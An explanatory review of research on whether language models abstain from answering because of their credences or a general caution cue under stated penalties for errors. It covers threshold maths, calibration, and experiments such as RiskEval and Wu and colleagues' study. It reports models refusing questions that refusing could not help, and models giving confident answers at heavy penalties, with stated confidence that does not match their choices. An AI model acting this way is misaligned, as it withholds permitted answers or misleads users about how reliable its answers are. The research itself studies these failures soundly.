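# Do language models abstain under penalties because of their credences, or because they were told to be careful?

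## The question and the scoring rule behind it

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Given a factual question, a model will usually give an answer, right or wrong, but it can also abstain, for example by replying "I don't know". Its coverage is the share of questions it answers. Some researchers try to influence abstention by stating a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt, much as some school exams deduct marks for them.

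Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 trivia questions when errors carry no penalty, but only 50 of the same 100 when the prompt adds that each wrong answer loses 3 points. The model may attach a degree of belief to each answer and have withheld those too uncertain to be worth the risk. Or the mention of a penalty may have made it more reluctant in general, as "please be careful" might have, so that it withheld 30 answers for reasons that had little to do with how likely each was to be right. Coverage drops from 0.80 to 0.50 either way, so the drop alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

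Moon (2026) argues in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that to benefit from following such a rule, a model must have abstention available as a reply, have a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and compare that estimate with the stakes. An instruction that merely names "I abstain" as a permitted reply meets only the first requirement, yet Moon argues that it can raise abstention by itself. A high abstention rate is therefore weak evidence that a model has weighed its chance of being right against the stakes.

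The difference matters to whoever reads the reply. If the model withholds the answers it considers least likely to be correct, then "I don't know" means it judged its answer too likely to be wrong to risk the stated penalty, and a user who presses for that answer anyway knows roughly how risky it is. The user can also put more trust in the answers the model does give, since each has met a threshold of confidence. If the model has only become more cautious, a withheld answer may be as good as any of the 50 it gave, and the user learns something about the prompt from the abstention but nothing about the question.

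### Credence and calibration

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number between 0 and 1. Here it always refers to belief that a given answer is correct, so a credence of 0.75 in "Lagos" means believing that "Lagos" has a 75% chance of being right.

The usual test of whether credences are accurate is calibration, the agreement between confidence and the frequency of correct answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain it with a weather forecaster, following the statistician A. P. Dawid. A very weak standard requires only that the forecaster's average forecast match the overall share of rainy days. Under Dawid's much stricter standard, it should rain on about 30 per cent of the days with a 30 per cent forecast, and likewise for every other number the forecaster gives.

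Even strict calibration doesn't guarantee that confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who announces a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence ranks answers, commonly with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random would give an AUROC of about 0.5.

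An agent can also act faithfully on bad credences, so whether a model's abstentions follow its credences is a separate question from whether it scores well. For example, a model whose credences all lie above 0.95 but which is right only half the time would answer every question under a penalty of 3 points. It would lose heavily while acting exactly as it should given its credences.

### From a penalty to a threshold

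Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and let a wrong answer lose λ points. An agent with credence p in its answer expects to gain 1 with probability p and to lose λ with probability 1 − p, so the expected score from answering is

p − λ(1 − p).

Abstaining is worth exactly 0. Answering pays when p − λ(1 − p) > 0, which rearranges to p(1 + λ) > λ, and so to

p > t, where t = λ/(1 + λ).

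The threshold t is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.75 for a penalty of 3 and 0.9 for a penalty of 9. The expected scores from answering at three sample credences are as follows.

| Penalty λ | Threshold t | Credence 0.6 | Credence 0.8 | Credence 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

Moon traces the idea to a 1970 paper by C. Chow on when a recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it.

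With no penalty the threshold is 0, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. It is therefore a little odd that the imaginary model left 20 questions blank at the outset. If the prompt said there was no penalty for errors, the model was already giving up expected points. If the prompt didn't mention scores, the model may have been acting as though there was some penalty. These two prompts are different baselines, and a fall in coverage means something different against each.

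### Two wordings of the same rule

Kalai and his co-authors, three of them at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, have put this rule into prompts in two ways. In the 2025 preprint the line after each question tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points while a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The expression t/(1 − t) is the threshold formula solved for λ. (For t = 0.75 the preprint prints a penalty of 2. The formula gives 3, and Moon uses 3 when testing this wording.)

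A 2026 *Nature* article by the same authors drops the penalty. In that version, which Moon reproduces, the prompt tells the model to abstain if its probability of being correct, p, is below t, and adds that an abstention counts as t of a correct answer. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Answering is therefore worth p on average and abstaining is worth t, so the threshold is t itself.

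The two versions reward the same decisions, because multiplying each score in the penalty version by 1 − t and then adding t yields the scores in the other:

- correct: (1 − t) × 1 + t = 1
- wrong: (1 − t) × (−t/(1 − t)) + t = 0
- abstention: (1 − t) × 0 + t = t

Moon writes this as R = t + (1 − t)U, where U is the average score on the penalty scale and R is the average score on the abstention-reward scale. Since 1 − t is positive, the choice with the higher expected score on one scale also has the higher expected score on the other.

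The scales differ in how large a success or failure looks. At t = 0.9, a policy that beats constant abstention by half a point per question on the penalty scale beats it by only 0.05 on the other, so Moon reports both. The equivalence also doesn't guarantee that a language model will treat the two texts alike, since one is worded in terms of losing points and the other in terms of earning them. Both texts give a direct instruction about when to abstain as well as the scores. This matters for the question of caution because a model could respond to the instruction without using the number in it.

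### Why the authors wanted the rule stated

Kalai and colleagues were trying to explain hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. In *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page about the research, OpenAI attributes them to standard training and evaluation procedures that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. The formal core of the argument is the zero-penalty case above. Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so an abstention can never beat a guess. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty, and developers who compete on test scores will end up with the one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found right-or-wrong grading in nine. This supports their claim about how benchmarks score models, but it is not direct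 evidence that models would hallucinate less if the scoring changed.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes telling models how wrong answers will be penalised, as some exams tell their candidates. India's JEE, NEET and GATE examinations and the American AMC mathematics contests have used marking schemes that penalise wrong answers or give partial credit for blanks, as did earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE. The instructions state the scheme, so candidates can work out when a guess is worthwhile. When the penalty is hidden, developers have to guess how cautious the grader wants a model to be, and no model can be best under every possible grader unless it is always right. Stating a confidence threshold allows one model to be best at all thresholds by adjusting to each. Ideally the penalty would reflect the real harm of an error, but the paper considers this impractical because harm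 varies with the problem, the application and the users, and it argues that an arbitrary threshold is enough if it is stated.

An example in the preprint shows what goes wrong when the prompt doesn't state a confidence threshold. The open model DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Kalai's birthday three times and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. "If you know" doesn't specify how confident the model must be, though a model with good credences should have abstained under almost any reading of it.

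Kalai and colleagues want models to have what they call behavioural calibration, meaning that at each stated threshold the model gives the most useful response in which it is at least that confident. An auditor can check for this by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without asking the model for a probability. The preprint left open whether existing models had the property. According to Moon, the 2026 article reports that four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but still scored worse at 0.75 and 0.9 than if they had abstained every time.

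### What researchers measure in place of a credence

The formula takes a credence as its input, but a model's credence can't be observed directly (and some would dispute that a model has any). Researchers instead use numbers they can observe, three of which are common.

The most direct measure of a model's credence is answer-token probability. A model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Multiplying these probabilities along an answer gives the probability that the model writes exactly that string, which depends on wording as well as belief. "Lagos", "It's Lagos" and "The city is Lagos" are the same answer, but the probability is divided among them, and Kalai and colleagues note that there may be exponentially many ways to phrase a correct response.

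Multiple-choice questions avoid the phrasing problem because the model only has to produce a letter, but the letter's probability also shifts for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Kalai and colleagues reprint plots for OpenAI's GPT-4 in which letter probabilities matched accuracy well before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards preferred replies, and much less well after it. Moon found a similar shift in four families of small open models. From one training stage to the next, the gap between the probability of the chosen letter and accuracy grew by 0.093 on average, while accuracy fell by only 0.005. Most of the growth looks like a uniform sharpening of the probabilities. After Moon corrected for that with a single scaling factor per model, AUROC differed between the stages by less than 0.02 in every family. Confidence therefore separated right answers from wrong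 ones about equally well at both stages, but its level changed, and a threshold depends on that level.

A model's stated confidence is the probability it gives, when asked, that its answer is correct. Moon asked for it in a second turn, after the model had answered, as a number from 0 to 100. The 12 model versions in the main experiment mostly gave numbers near the top of the scale, but when forced to answer, they were right on only 35 to 61 per cent of the questions. If the numbers are taken literally, the models should answer nearly every question at any ordinary penalty. The models may really be that sure, or a high number may simply be the usual way for text of this kind to continue, and the reports alone cannot show which.

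P(True) is the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is correct. Moon shows the model the question and its proposed answer in a fresh chat, with true and false as lettered options. Moon then reads the probabilities of the two letters and averages over both orders of the options, so that a preference for the letter A does not count as confidence. Raw P(True) still needs to be calibrated before it is compared with a threshold. When Moon used a policy of answering every question whose raw P(True) exceeded 0.75, it scored 0.650, lower than the 0.75 earned by always abstaining.

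The translation, called recalibration, uses graded answers to map each raw value to the share of answers with similar values that were right. This makes P(True) more useful but less like a credence, because the corrected number depends on an answer key that the model doesn't have. The correction also may not carry over to new questions. Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, whose questions range from popular subjects to obscure ones. At a threshold of 0.75, the resulting policy again scored lower than always abstaining.

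Stated confidence and P(True) are also hard to interpret because both concern a particular answer, and models are prone to answer drift, where the answer to the same question changes between prompts. Moon measured both signals on the answer a model gives when told never to abstain, which may differ from the answer it would have given or withheld under a penalty. In Moon's data, comparisons between abstentions and P(True) came out differently depending on how the analysis handled such changes. So when a model reports 95 per cent confidence in an answer and then declines the question at a threshold of 0.75, it may not have acted on its credence, it may have misreported that credence, or the report and the abstention may concern different answers.

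## What a fixed-credence agent would drop, and what a caution cue would do instead

The credence explanation predicts which questions a model answers at each penalty, and several of these predictions hold whatever the credences are. They are easiest to derive for a fixed-credence agent, an idealised agent whose credences don't change with the penalty and which answers a question exactly when its credence exceeds the threshold t.

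### The pattern of a fixed-credence agent's choices

The threshold rises with the penalty, so if λ₂ is larger than λ₁, any credence above t₂ is also above t₁. The agent would therefore answer at λ₁ every question it answers at λ₂, so the sets of answered questions are nested.

When the penalty rises from λ₁ to λ₂, a fixed-credence agent stops answering the questions where its credence is above t₁ but no higher than t₂. These are the questions it was least confident about among those it answered at λ₁. If the agent is also calibrated, its accuracy on them should be between t₁ and t₂, because it should match the agent's average credence in those answers.

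Moon turns nesting into two checks: coverage must not rise with the threshold, and the model must not answer a question it declined at a lower threshold. Neither check requires an answer key or an estimate of the model's credence. Testing the between-thresholds prediction requires an answer key and the answers the model withheld, which researchers can get by telling it never to abstain.

Suppose the agent faces ten questions, and its credences in its best answers are .95, .92, .85, .80, .70, .65, .60, .55, .45 and .30. With no penalty, it answers all ten. The table shows what it does as the penalty rises.

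| Penalty λ | Threshold t | Questions answered | Expected accuracy | Credences newly dropped | Their average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .5 | 8 | .75 | .45, .30 | .375 |
| 3 | .75 | 4 | .88 | .70, .65, .60, .55 | .625 |
| 9 | .9 | 2 | .935 | .85, .80 | .825 |

Each average in the last column lies between the threshold in its own row and the threshold in the row before. The four answers the agent drops at λ = 3 are all more likely right than wrong, and two or three of them will usually be correct. A model that follows its credences will therefore withhold many correct answers, so finding some among its abstentions is not evidence against the credence explanation.

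A model with the same credences might also cut its answers from eight to four at λ = 3, but pick the four at random. Its kept answers would be right .75 of the time, the same as all eight. Its expected score would be 0.04 points, against 2.08 for the fixed-credence agent and 0.08 for answering all eight. Random choice does badly because some wrong decisions about whether to answer lose many more points than others. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that each wrong decision lowers the expected score by (1 + λ) times the distance between the credence and the threshold. At λ = 3, declining the .95 question loses 4 × .20 = 0.8 points on average, while answering the .70 question loses only 4 × .05 = 0.2.

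With so few questions, chance would obscure most of this. The four answers that the fixed-credence agent drops at λ = 3 have about a 15 per cent chance of all being right. With 100 dropped answers and a true accuracy of .625, the observed accuracy would usually fall between .53 and .72, a range narrow enough to test the prediction.

Even then, a model can fairly easily satisfy the between-thresholds prediction without using credences to choose which answers to drop. If it answers the top four questions at λ = 3 and drops two of them at random at λ = 9, the dropped answers are right .88 of the time on average, which is inside the predicted range of .75 to .9. Comparing dropped answers with kept ones is more informative. The fixed-credence agent's dropped answers are right .825 of the time and its kept answers .935, while under random dropping both rates average .88.

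### Selectivity and penalty response

A third kind of model drops the four least likely of the eight answers whenever the prompt contains any cautionary wording, whatever the value of λ. At λ = 3 it behaves like the fixed-credence agent and earns the same 2.08 points. But at λ = 1 it would drop the same four answers even though all four were worth giving, and at λ = 9 it would still answer the .85 and .80 questions at an expected loss.

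This model is selective, meaning the answers it drops are more often wrong than those it keeps. It has no penalty response, because its abstention doesn't change with the size of the penalty if the wording stays the same. The two properties are separate, so there are four combinations. In the next table, all four models have the ten credences above and answer the same eight questions when the prompt contains no cautionary wording. Models that choose at random choose from those eight.

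| Answers dropped | Number depends on λ | Answers given at λ = 1, 3, 9 | Expected score at λ = 1, 3, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely | Yes | 8, 4, 2 | 4.04, 2.08, 0.70 |
| Least likely | No | 4, 4, 4 | 3.04, 2.08, −0.80 |
| Random | Yes | 8, 4, 2 | 4.04, 0.04, −2.95 |
| Random | No | 4, 4, 4 | 2.02, 0.04, −5.90 |

Coverage alone can't distinguish the fixed-credence agent from a model that reads the penalty carefully but then drops answers at random. At λ = 3, the scores depend only on selectivity, so an experiment that compares a neutral prompt with a single penalty can't measure penalty response. Measuring it requires at least two penalties presented in the same wording.

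If a model drops the answers it is least confident in but doesn't respond to the size of the penalty, both credence and caution are at work. The prompt's wording determines how many answers it drops, and its credences determine which ones. A user can infer from "I don't know" that the model was less confident in that answer than in most others, but not that its credence fell below the threshold in the prompt.

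Psychologists have drawn the same distinction in research on human memory. In *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) compared people who had to answer every question with people who could withhold answers. Those free to withhold gave more accurate reports but usually reported less. Koriat and Goldsmith reported that both effects depended on the strength of the incentive for accuracy and on how well people monitored their own memory. The incentive corresponds roughly to the penalty, and good monitoring makes selectivity possible. *No Special K!* (2007) reports two experiments on questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, one of which varied the penalty for errors. The analysis used signal detection theory, which also separates where a person sets the cut-off for answering from how well the person's confidence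 distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

### What blurs the pattern

Real models could depart from the fixed-credence pattern and still be using credences. In the simplest case, the agent is poorly calibrated. Suppose its credences are all .20 too high. It drops the same questions in the same order, and its answered sets are still nested, but the four answers it drops at λ = 3 are right only .425 of the time, below the predicted range of .5 to .75. The four it keeps are right .68 of the time, and its expected score is −1.12, worse than abstaining on every question. If its credences were unrelated to accuracy, its drops would look random to a grader. Low selectivity can therefore mean either that the model isn't consulting its credences or that its credences don't track accuracy, and a researcher needs a separate measure of confidence to tell which.

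Noise in the decisions causes a different problem. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, describe a model's yes-or-no decisions with a formula that, applied to abstention, reads

log odds of answering = α + β × (log odds of credence − log odds of t).

The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p), so a credence of .80 has odds of 4. The slope β sets how sharply behaviour changes around the threshold. A very large β gives the all-or-nothing agent described so far, and a small one gives an agent that often answers when its credence is below its threshold or abstains when it is above. In Smolin and Wilder's data, belief was only weakly and noisily related to action in the less capable models, while the more capable ones came closer to a sharp threshold.

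The odds of t are λ, so with α = 0 and β = 1 the odds of answering equal the odds of being right divided by λ. At λ = 3 this noisy agent answers the .80 question 57 per cent of the time and the .70 question 44 per cent of the time. On average it answers 6.8, 4.7 and 2.7 of the ten questions at penalties of 1, 3 and 9. If the noise is independent across prompts, then on average the agent will decline one of the ten questions at λ = 1 but answer that same question at λ = 3, which breaks nesting even though its credences have not changed.

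With these settings, each question, whatever its credence, is three times as likely to be answered at λ = 1 and declined at λ = 3 (a drop) as the other way around (a reversal). For a model that decides noisily but ignores the penalty, drops and reversals are equally likely. A few reversals therefore prove little, but comparing the number of drops with the number of reversals can still reveal a penalty response. Moon found reversals and gives decision noise as one possible cause. Moon's models always chose the most probable next token, so any noise came from the altered wording of the prompt and not from random sampling.

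Letting credence and penalty have separate weights turns the formula into a description of all four combinations:

log odds of answering = α + β × (log odds of credence) − γ × log λ.

Here β measures selectivity if the credences are informative, γ measures penalty response, and a general caution cue lowers α. For the noisy fixed-credence agent, β equals γ. When β and γ differ, the model still uses its confidence but sets its threshold for answering in the wrong place. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern for Google's open model Gemma 3 27B in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using a linear rule in percentages. Each extra point of confidence offset only about 0.66 points of the instructed threshold, so the model abstained more than the instruction required. Its general bias towards abstaining, the counterpart of a change in α,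 was about one percentage point.

Risk aversion also moves the cut. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that the price someone will pay for a bet doesn't reveal their credence, because an extra pound is usually worth less to a person the more they already have. A rational person may therefore refuse a bet with a positive expected payoff. Points in a prompt could work the same way. If our agent counts each point lost as two, it treats a stated penalty of 3 as 6. It then answers 5, 2 and 1 questions at penalties of 1, 3 and 9, instead of 8, 4 and 2. Its answered sets are nested, and it still drops the least likely answers first. But the answers it drops between 1 and 3 are right .78 of the time on average, above the predicted range. Smolin and Wilder found that models often required a higher degree of belief when the same decision was worded as a bet. They note that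 risk aversion could make this rational, but take no position on whether it is.

Finally, the pattern can't appear if an agent already abstains on every question. The agent in the example does so at any penalty above 19, so raising the penalty from 20 to 100 changes nothing. Moon's models came close to this when the prompt named "I abstain" as a reply, since they already abstained on 93 per cent of questions at a threshold of .5. For the final version of one of them, OLMo 3 7B, Moon points out that the flat abstention would fit credences below .5 on 483 of 500 questions. When made to answer those questions, the model was right on only 32 per cent. The pattern can also be missing because a model hardly ever abstains. If its credences are all above .99, even a penalty of 99 gives it no reason to stop answering.

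### Credences that move with the stakes

All of this assumes that the penalty changes how the agent acts on its credences but not the credences themselves. Kant describes a counterexample in a passage from the *Critique of Pure Reason*, reprinted in the blog post *A Bet Disconcerts Him*. A man asserts his opinion with complete assurance and would stake one ducat on it, but when someone asks him to stake ten, he notices for the first time that he might be wrong.

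In the usual theory of credence, which comes from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, credences don't vary with the stakes. An agent has one degree of belief in a proposition at a given time, and Ramsey took this to imply a willingness to bet on it "at the same odds for any stake". In *Stakes and Beliefs*, the philosopher Brad Armendt (2009) defines a stake-sensitive belief as a single, persistent belief whose strength varies with what the believer takes to depend on its truth. But behaviour can also respond to stakes when belief does not vary. Armendt (2007) observes in *Stake-Invariant Belief* that when a lot depends on the outcome, people choose more conservatively, think longer, and are more careful about what they assert, though their beliefs may be the same throughout.

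People may also just change their minds. Armendt imagines John leaving home without an umbrella, not worried about a storm, and then learning that his sister is out at sea in a small sailboat. If John now thinks a storm more likely, his belief may have been stake-sensitive all along, or the news may have made him reconsider. The news might even be evidence about the weather, since his sister may sail only when the forecast is good. A penalty in a prompt could be evidence too. If heavy penalties suggest trick questions, a model has a decent reason to lower its credences when it reads that a wrong answer loses 9 points.

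Stakes-dependent credence is a serious rival because it can reproduce the fixed-credence agent's choices exactly. Suppose an agent answers whenever its credence is above .5, whatever the penalty, but stating a penalty of λ divides the odds of each of its credences by λ. At λ = 3, its credence in the .80 answer falls to .57, so it answers, and its credence in the .70 answer falls to .44, so it abstains. It drops the same four questions as the fixed-credence agent, and at λ = 9 it answers the same two. The choices match at every penalty because p/(1 − p) divided by λ exceeds 1 exactly when p exceeds λ/(1 + λ), the fixed-credence agent's threshold. We therefore can't distinguish the two agents by their answers and abstentions.

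For an answer that is right 80 per cent of the time, the fixed-credence agent would still report .80 confidence under the λ = 3 prompt, while the stake-sensitive agent would report .57. We can therefore tell them apart by measuring confidence under each penalty and checking whether it shifts and whether it stays calibrated. Wang and colleagues asked models for their confidence at penalties from 0.1 to 100 and found little change. This is only weak evidence against stakes-dependent credence in those models. Their abstention hardly changed either, so there was little penalty response to explain, and stated confidence may not match credence.

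Ramsey's remark suggests another test, which multiplies all the points by ten so that a correct answer earns 10 and a wrong one loses 30. The threshold is still .75, so a fixed-credence agent that cares only about expected points should answer the same questions. A change in coverage would point to risk aversion, credences that depend on the size of the stakes, or caution triggered by the larger numbers. The test couldn't distinguish these explanations, but no change would count against all three.

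### Tests that still separate the explanations

Changing only the number in the prompt is still the cleanest test of penalty response. If the model is responding to a caution cue in the wording, there should be about as many reversals as drops. If it is comparing its credence with the threshold, there should be clearly more drops than reversals, unless abstention is already near 0 or 100 per cent. Grading the withheld answers tests selectivity, even when the model's cutoff for abstaining is in the wrong place.

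A placebo caution instruction urges care without stating any penalty. A fixed-credence agent told that mistakes are serious has to guess how large the penalty is, and it may reasonably drop its weakest answers. So a fall in coverage under the placebo doesn't refute the credence explanation. A fall of about the same size under the placebo and under every stated penalty would count against it, provided coverage still had room to move.

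A model can pass all these tests and still not use credences. Nesting is easy to satisfy, and Moon calls it necessary but not sufficient for following the threshold. A model that ignores the penalty and always declines the same 90 questions out of 100 has perfectly nested answers. So does one that drops the longest questions first and drops more of them as the penalty rises. If long questions also tend to be hard, the answers it drops will be wrong more often than those it keeps, so it will show selectivity as well as penalty response. A model could also have learned which kinds of question are difficult for models in general and decline those, without estimating whether its own answer is right. Moon calls this a difficulty prior and distinguishes it from self-knowledge.

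More demanding tests have the same limit. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reported beliefs contain everything a model knows that bears on its decision. For abstention, this means that among answers with a reported credence of, say, .70, those the model withholds should be right as often as those it gives. If the withheld answers are right less often, the model is acting on information that its report left out. Noisy agents and some kinds of risk-averse agents also meet this requirement, so a failure is unlikely to be accidental. But Yamin and colleagues point out that an agent that acts at random and reports a random number as its belief would pass too. They therefore also require choices to shift systematically with the reported belief. Meeting both conditions shows only that some nearly rational agent with those beliefs could have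 made the same choices.

If a model abstains on the questions where its confidence is low, that doesn't show that the low confidence caused the abstentions. The model could have learned from its training text that certain questions go with both low confidence and "I don't know", and produce both without either one depending on the other. To rule that out, a researcher has to change the model's confidence while holding the question and the penalty fixed, and see whether its abstention changes too.

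## Experiments that raise the stated penalty

Four research groups have asked commercial and open models the same questions at several levels of stakes, and their results seem to conflict. Some models answered nearly every question even when the penalty for an error was 100 points, while others abstained more as the stakes rose.

### Models that kept answering

Wang and colleagues designed their test, RiskEval, to vary only the stated penalty. The prompt addresses the model as a careful expert test-taker, explains the scoring rule, including that replying "ABSTAIN" earns 0, and asks for a best answer and a numeric confidence. The penalty ranges from 0.1 to 100, which moves the threshold from .09 to .99. The prompt never mentions the threshold, because the researchers wanted to see whether models would work out for themselves when abstaining has the better expected score.

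The experiments covered ten models from April to December 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the open model DeepSeek-V3.2. The questions came from three benchmarks: GSM8K (school-level maths problems), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (very hard questions from dozens of academic fields). On all three, the models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose.

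Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found the same on GSM8K with 11 models, from GPT-4o (2024) to Moonshot's Kimi K2 (mid-2025). They used penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100, and a control prompt that allowed "I don't know" but mentioned no points. The penalty prompts also told the model to maximise its expected reward. The models were right 85 to 96 per cent of the time, and abstention stayed near zero. That accuracy doesn't justify answering everything at the highest penalty, because even a model that is right 96 per cent of the time would lose about 3 points per question on average.

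On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, no model abstained in about 70,000 replies, although error rates ranged from 6 to 36 per cent. A fault in recording the "I don't know" option seems unlikely, because the same multiple-choice format recorded abstentions on GPQA.

A model that drops no answers isn't applying the threshold implied by its prompt, unless its credences are all extremely high. The flat results also count against the caution explanation, because a warning that an error loses 100 points should make a model cautious if anything does, and here it had almost no effect. Selectivity can't be measured because there are no dropped answers to grade.

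A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. Mohamadi and colleagues print an excerpt in which DeepSeek-V3, at λ = 5, called a salary problem ambiguous, noted that it could lose 5 points and wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply, but then gave a wrong number. In another, at λ = 25, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned possible ambiguity in a problem whose answer is 7 + 21 + 12 = 40 kittens, and abstained. Neither model estimated its probability of being right in these excerpts.

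### Stated confidence and the missing abstentions

RiskEval collects each model's confidence along with its answer, so it can check whether the models answered because they were sure. Wang and colleagues define policy consistency as the share of decisions that agree with the threshold rule, given the model's stated confidence. On HLE and GPQA, policy consistency was high up to a penalty (λ) of 5 and dropped abruptly from 10 upwards. A model that behaves identically at every penalty could produce the same drop, although Wang and colleagues describe it as a transition into unstable behaviour. If a model always answers and always reports .85 confidence, the average that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 reported on HLE, all of its decisions are consistent at λ = 5, where the threshold is .83, and none are at λ = 10, where it is .91.

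Their other measure, normalised regret, is the distance between the stated confidence and the threshold on each inconsistent decision. It treats stated confidence as accurate, so it favours overconfident models. At penalties of 10 and above on HLE, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-Thinking had the lowest regret, .025, because its stated confidence averaged about .94, close to the threshold. GPT-5-nano had the highest, .368, because its stated confidence averaged only .51, yet it lost fewer points than Qwen3-Next-Thinking.

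Results on GPQA are harder to explain by overconfidence. GPT-5-nano's stated confidence there averaged about .68 and was fairly well calibrated, differing from accuracy by about .09 on average within groups of similarly confident answers. At penalties of 10 or more, an agent with that confidence should nearly always abstain, but GPT-5-nano nearly always answered, and only 0.5 per cent of its decisions agreed with the rule. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's real credence might be higher than the number it reports, but if GPT-5-nano was acting on such credences, they must have been far less accurate than its reports.

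Calibration, like stated confidence, stayed steady as the penalty rose. The researchers also tried telling the models to use their confidence when choosing whether to answer or abstain, and to abstain if not confident enough "to avoid the penalty". Abstention, regret and policy consistency barely changed. The added text both urged caution and asked the models to consult their confidence, so the result supports neither explanation for these models under this prompt. Other wording may have counteracted the added text, since every version of the prompt asked the model to "provide your best answer", which a model could take as an instruction to answer.

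Wang and colleagues then applied the rule themselves, replacing each model's decision with the one its stated confidence implied. They divided the scores by 1 + λ, so a model that answers everything scores its accuracy minus the threshold, and a model that always abstains scores 0. The table gives average scores over penalties of 10 and above, before and after this replacement.

| Model | HLE | GPQA | GSM8K |
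|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 → −0.004 | −0.274 → 0.000 | 0.005 → 0.002 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 → −0.169 | −0.063 → 0.007 | 0.019 → 0.030 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −0.853 → −0.169 | −0.289 → −0.019 | 0.001 → 0.006 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | −0.862 → −0.295 | −0.590 → −0.152 | −0.106 → −0.099 |

GPT-5-nano gained more than any other model on HLE, but it would have gained slightly more by abstaining every time. Its stated confidence averaged .51, so it must rarely have exceeded a threshold above .9, and the rule probably discarded nearly all of its answers. None of the ten models reached a score of zero on HLE, even with the rule. These gains show how many points the models had been losing by answering, but they are weak evidence that stated confidence picks out the right answers. On GSM8K, the rule lowered GPT-5-nano's score because the model was underconfident, reporting about .81 confidence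 on problems it nearly always solved.

### Splitting the decision into steps

A model might fail to abstain because it can't interpret the stakes, can't judge its own answer, or can't combine the two while also solving the problem. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these possibilities in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*. They tested six models from 2024, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on four-option questions from MedQA, GPQA and the general knowledge benchmark MMLU. The models could refuse by replying "N". The researchers varied both the reward for a correct answer and the loss for a wrong one, though only the ratio of loss to reward matters for the threshold.

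Two extreme settings are informative because the best choice barely depends on what the model knows. In one, a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could never beat refusing, yet the models refused only 6 to 42 per cent of GPQA questions. In the other, a correct answer earned a point and a wrong one lost nothing, so refusing could never help, but the models still refused some questions.

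The models also refused some questions when a correct answer earned 4 or 8 points and an error lost 1. The thresholds are then .20 and .11. If an agent's credences over four options add up to 1, its credence in its favourite is at least .25, so it should always answer. A loss-averse agent might still refuse, but loss aversion can't explain refusals when errors carry no penalty. Those refusals look like general caution or a misreading of the rule.

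To test whether the models could interpret the stakes, Wu and colleagues removed the question and offered a pure gamble with four choices, worded in 100 different ways. When a win earned nothing, the models now refused 93 to 99 per cent of the time. They also nearly always refused the other gambles with a negative expected payoff. So the models could interpret the payoffs, at least when they didn't also have to answer a question.

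The researchers therefore split the task into three separate prompts. The first asked only for an answer, the second for the probability that this answer was correct, and the third for a decision based on expected value. The table gives average scores on GPQA as a fraction of the maximum. Always refusing scores 0.

| Points if right / wrong | Threshold | Stakes not mentioned | Stakes in one prompt | Three prompts |
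|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / −8 | .89 | −3.66 | −3.47 | −1.31 |
| 1 / −4 | .80 | −1.59 | −1.52 | −0.94 |
| 4 / −1 | .20 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 8 / −1 | .11 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Listing the same three steps in a single prompt gave no consistent improvement, which fits the failure of RiskEval's added instruction. The newer reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, both from January 2025, followed the same pattern. With 8 points at stake on GPQA, stating the stakes moved o3-mini's score from −1.69 to −1.74 and DeepSeek-R1's from −1.68 to −1.41. Splitting the task into three prompts raised the scores to −0.52 and −0.23. At low stakes, splitting the task lowered scores because the models refused questions that were worth a guess. Wu and colleagues suggest not offering the option to refuse in those cases.

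A model can score higher without refusing the right questions. If answering everything earns a negative score, refusing at random raises it. Randomly refusing 5 per cent of the GPQA questions would raise the score from −3.66 to −3.48, about as much as stating the stakes did. But random refusals can't raise a score above zero, and they lower any positive score.

This is a rough test of selectivity, which some models pass when given three prompts. GPT-4o's score on MedQA, with 8 points at stake, rose from 0.147 to 0.475. The first of the three prompts was identical to the prompt that didn't mention stakes, so the underlying answers should be nearly the same. The gain must therefore come mostly from which answers the model refused.

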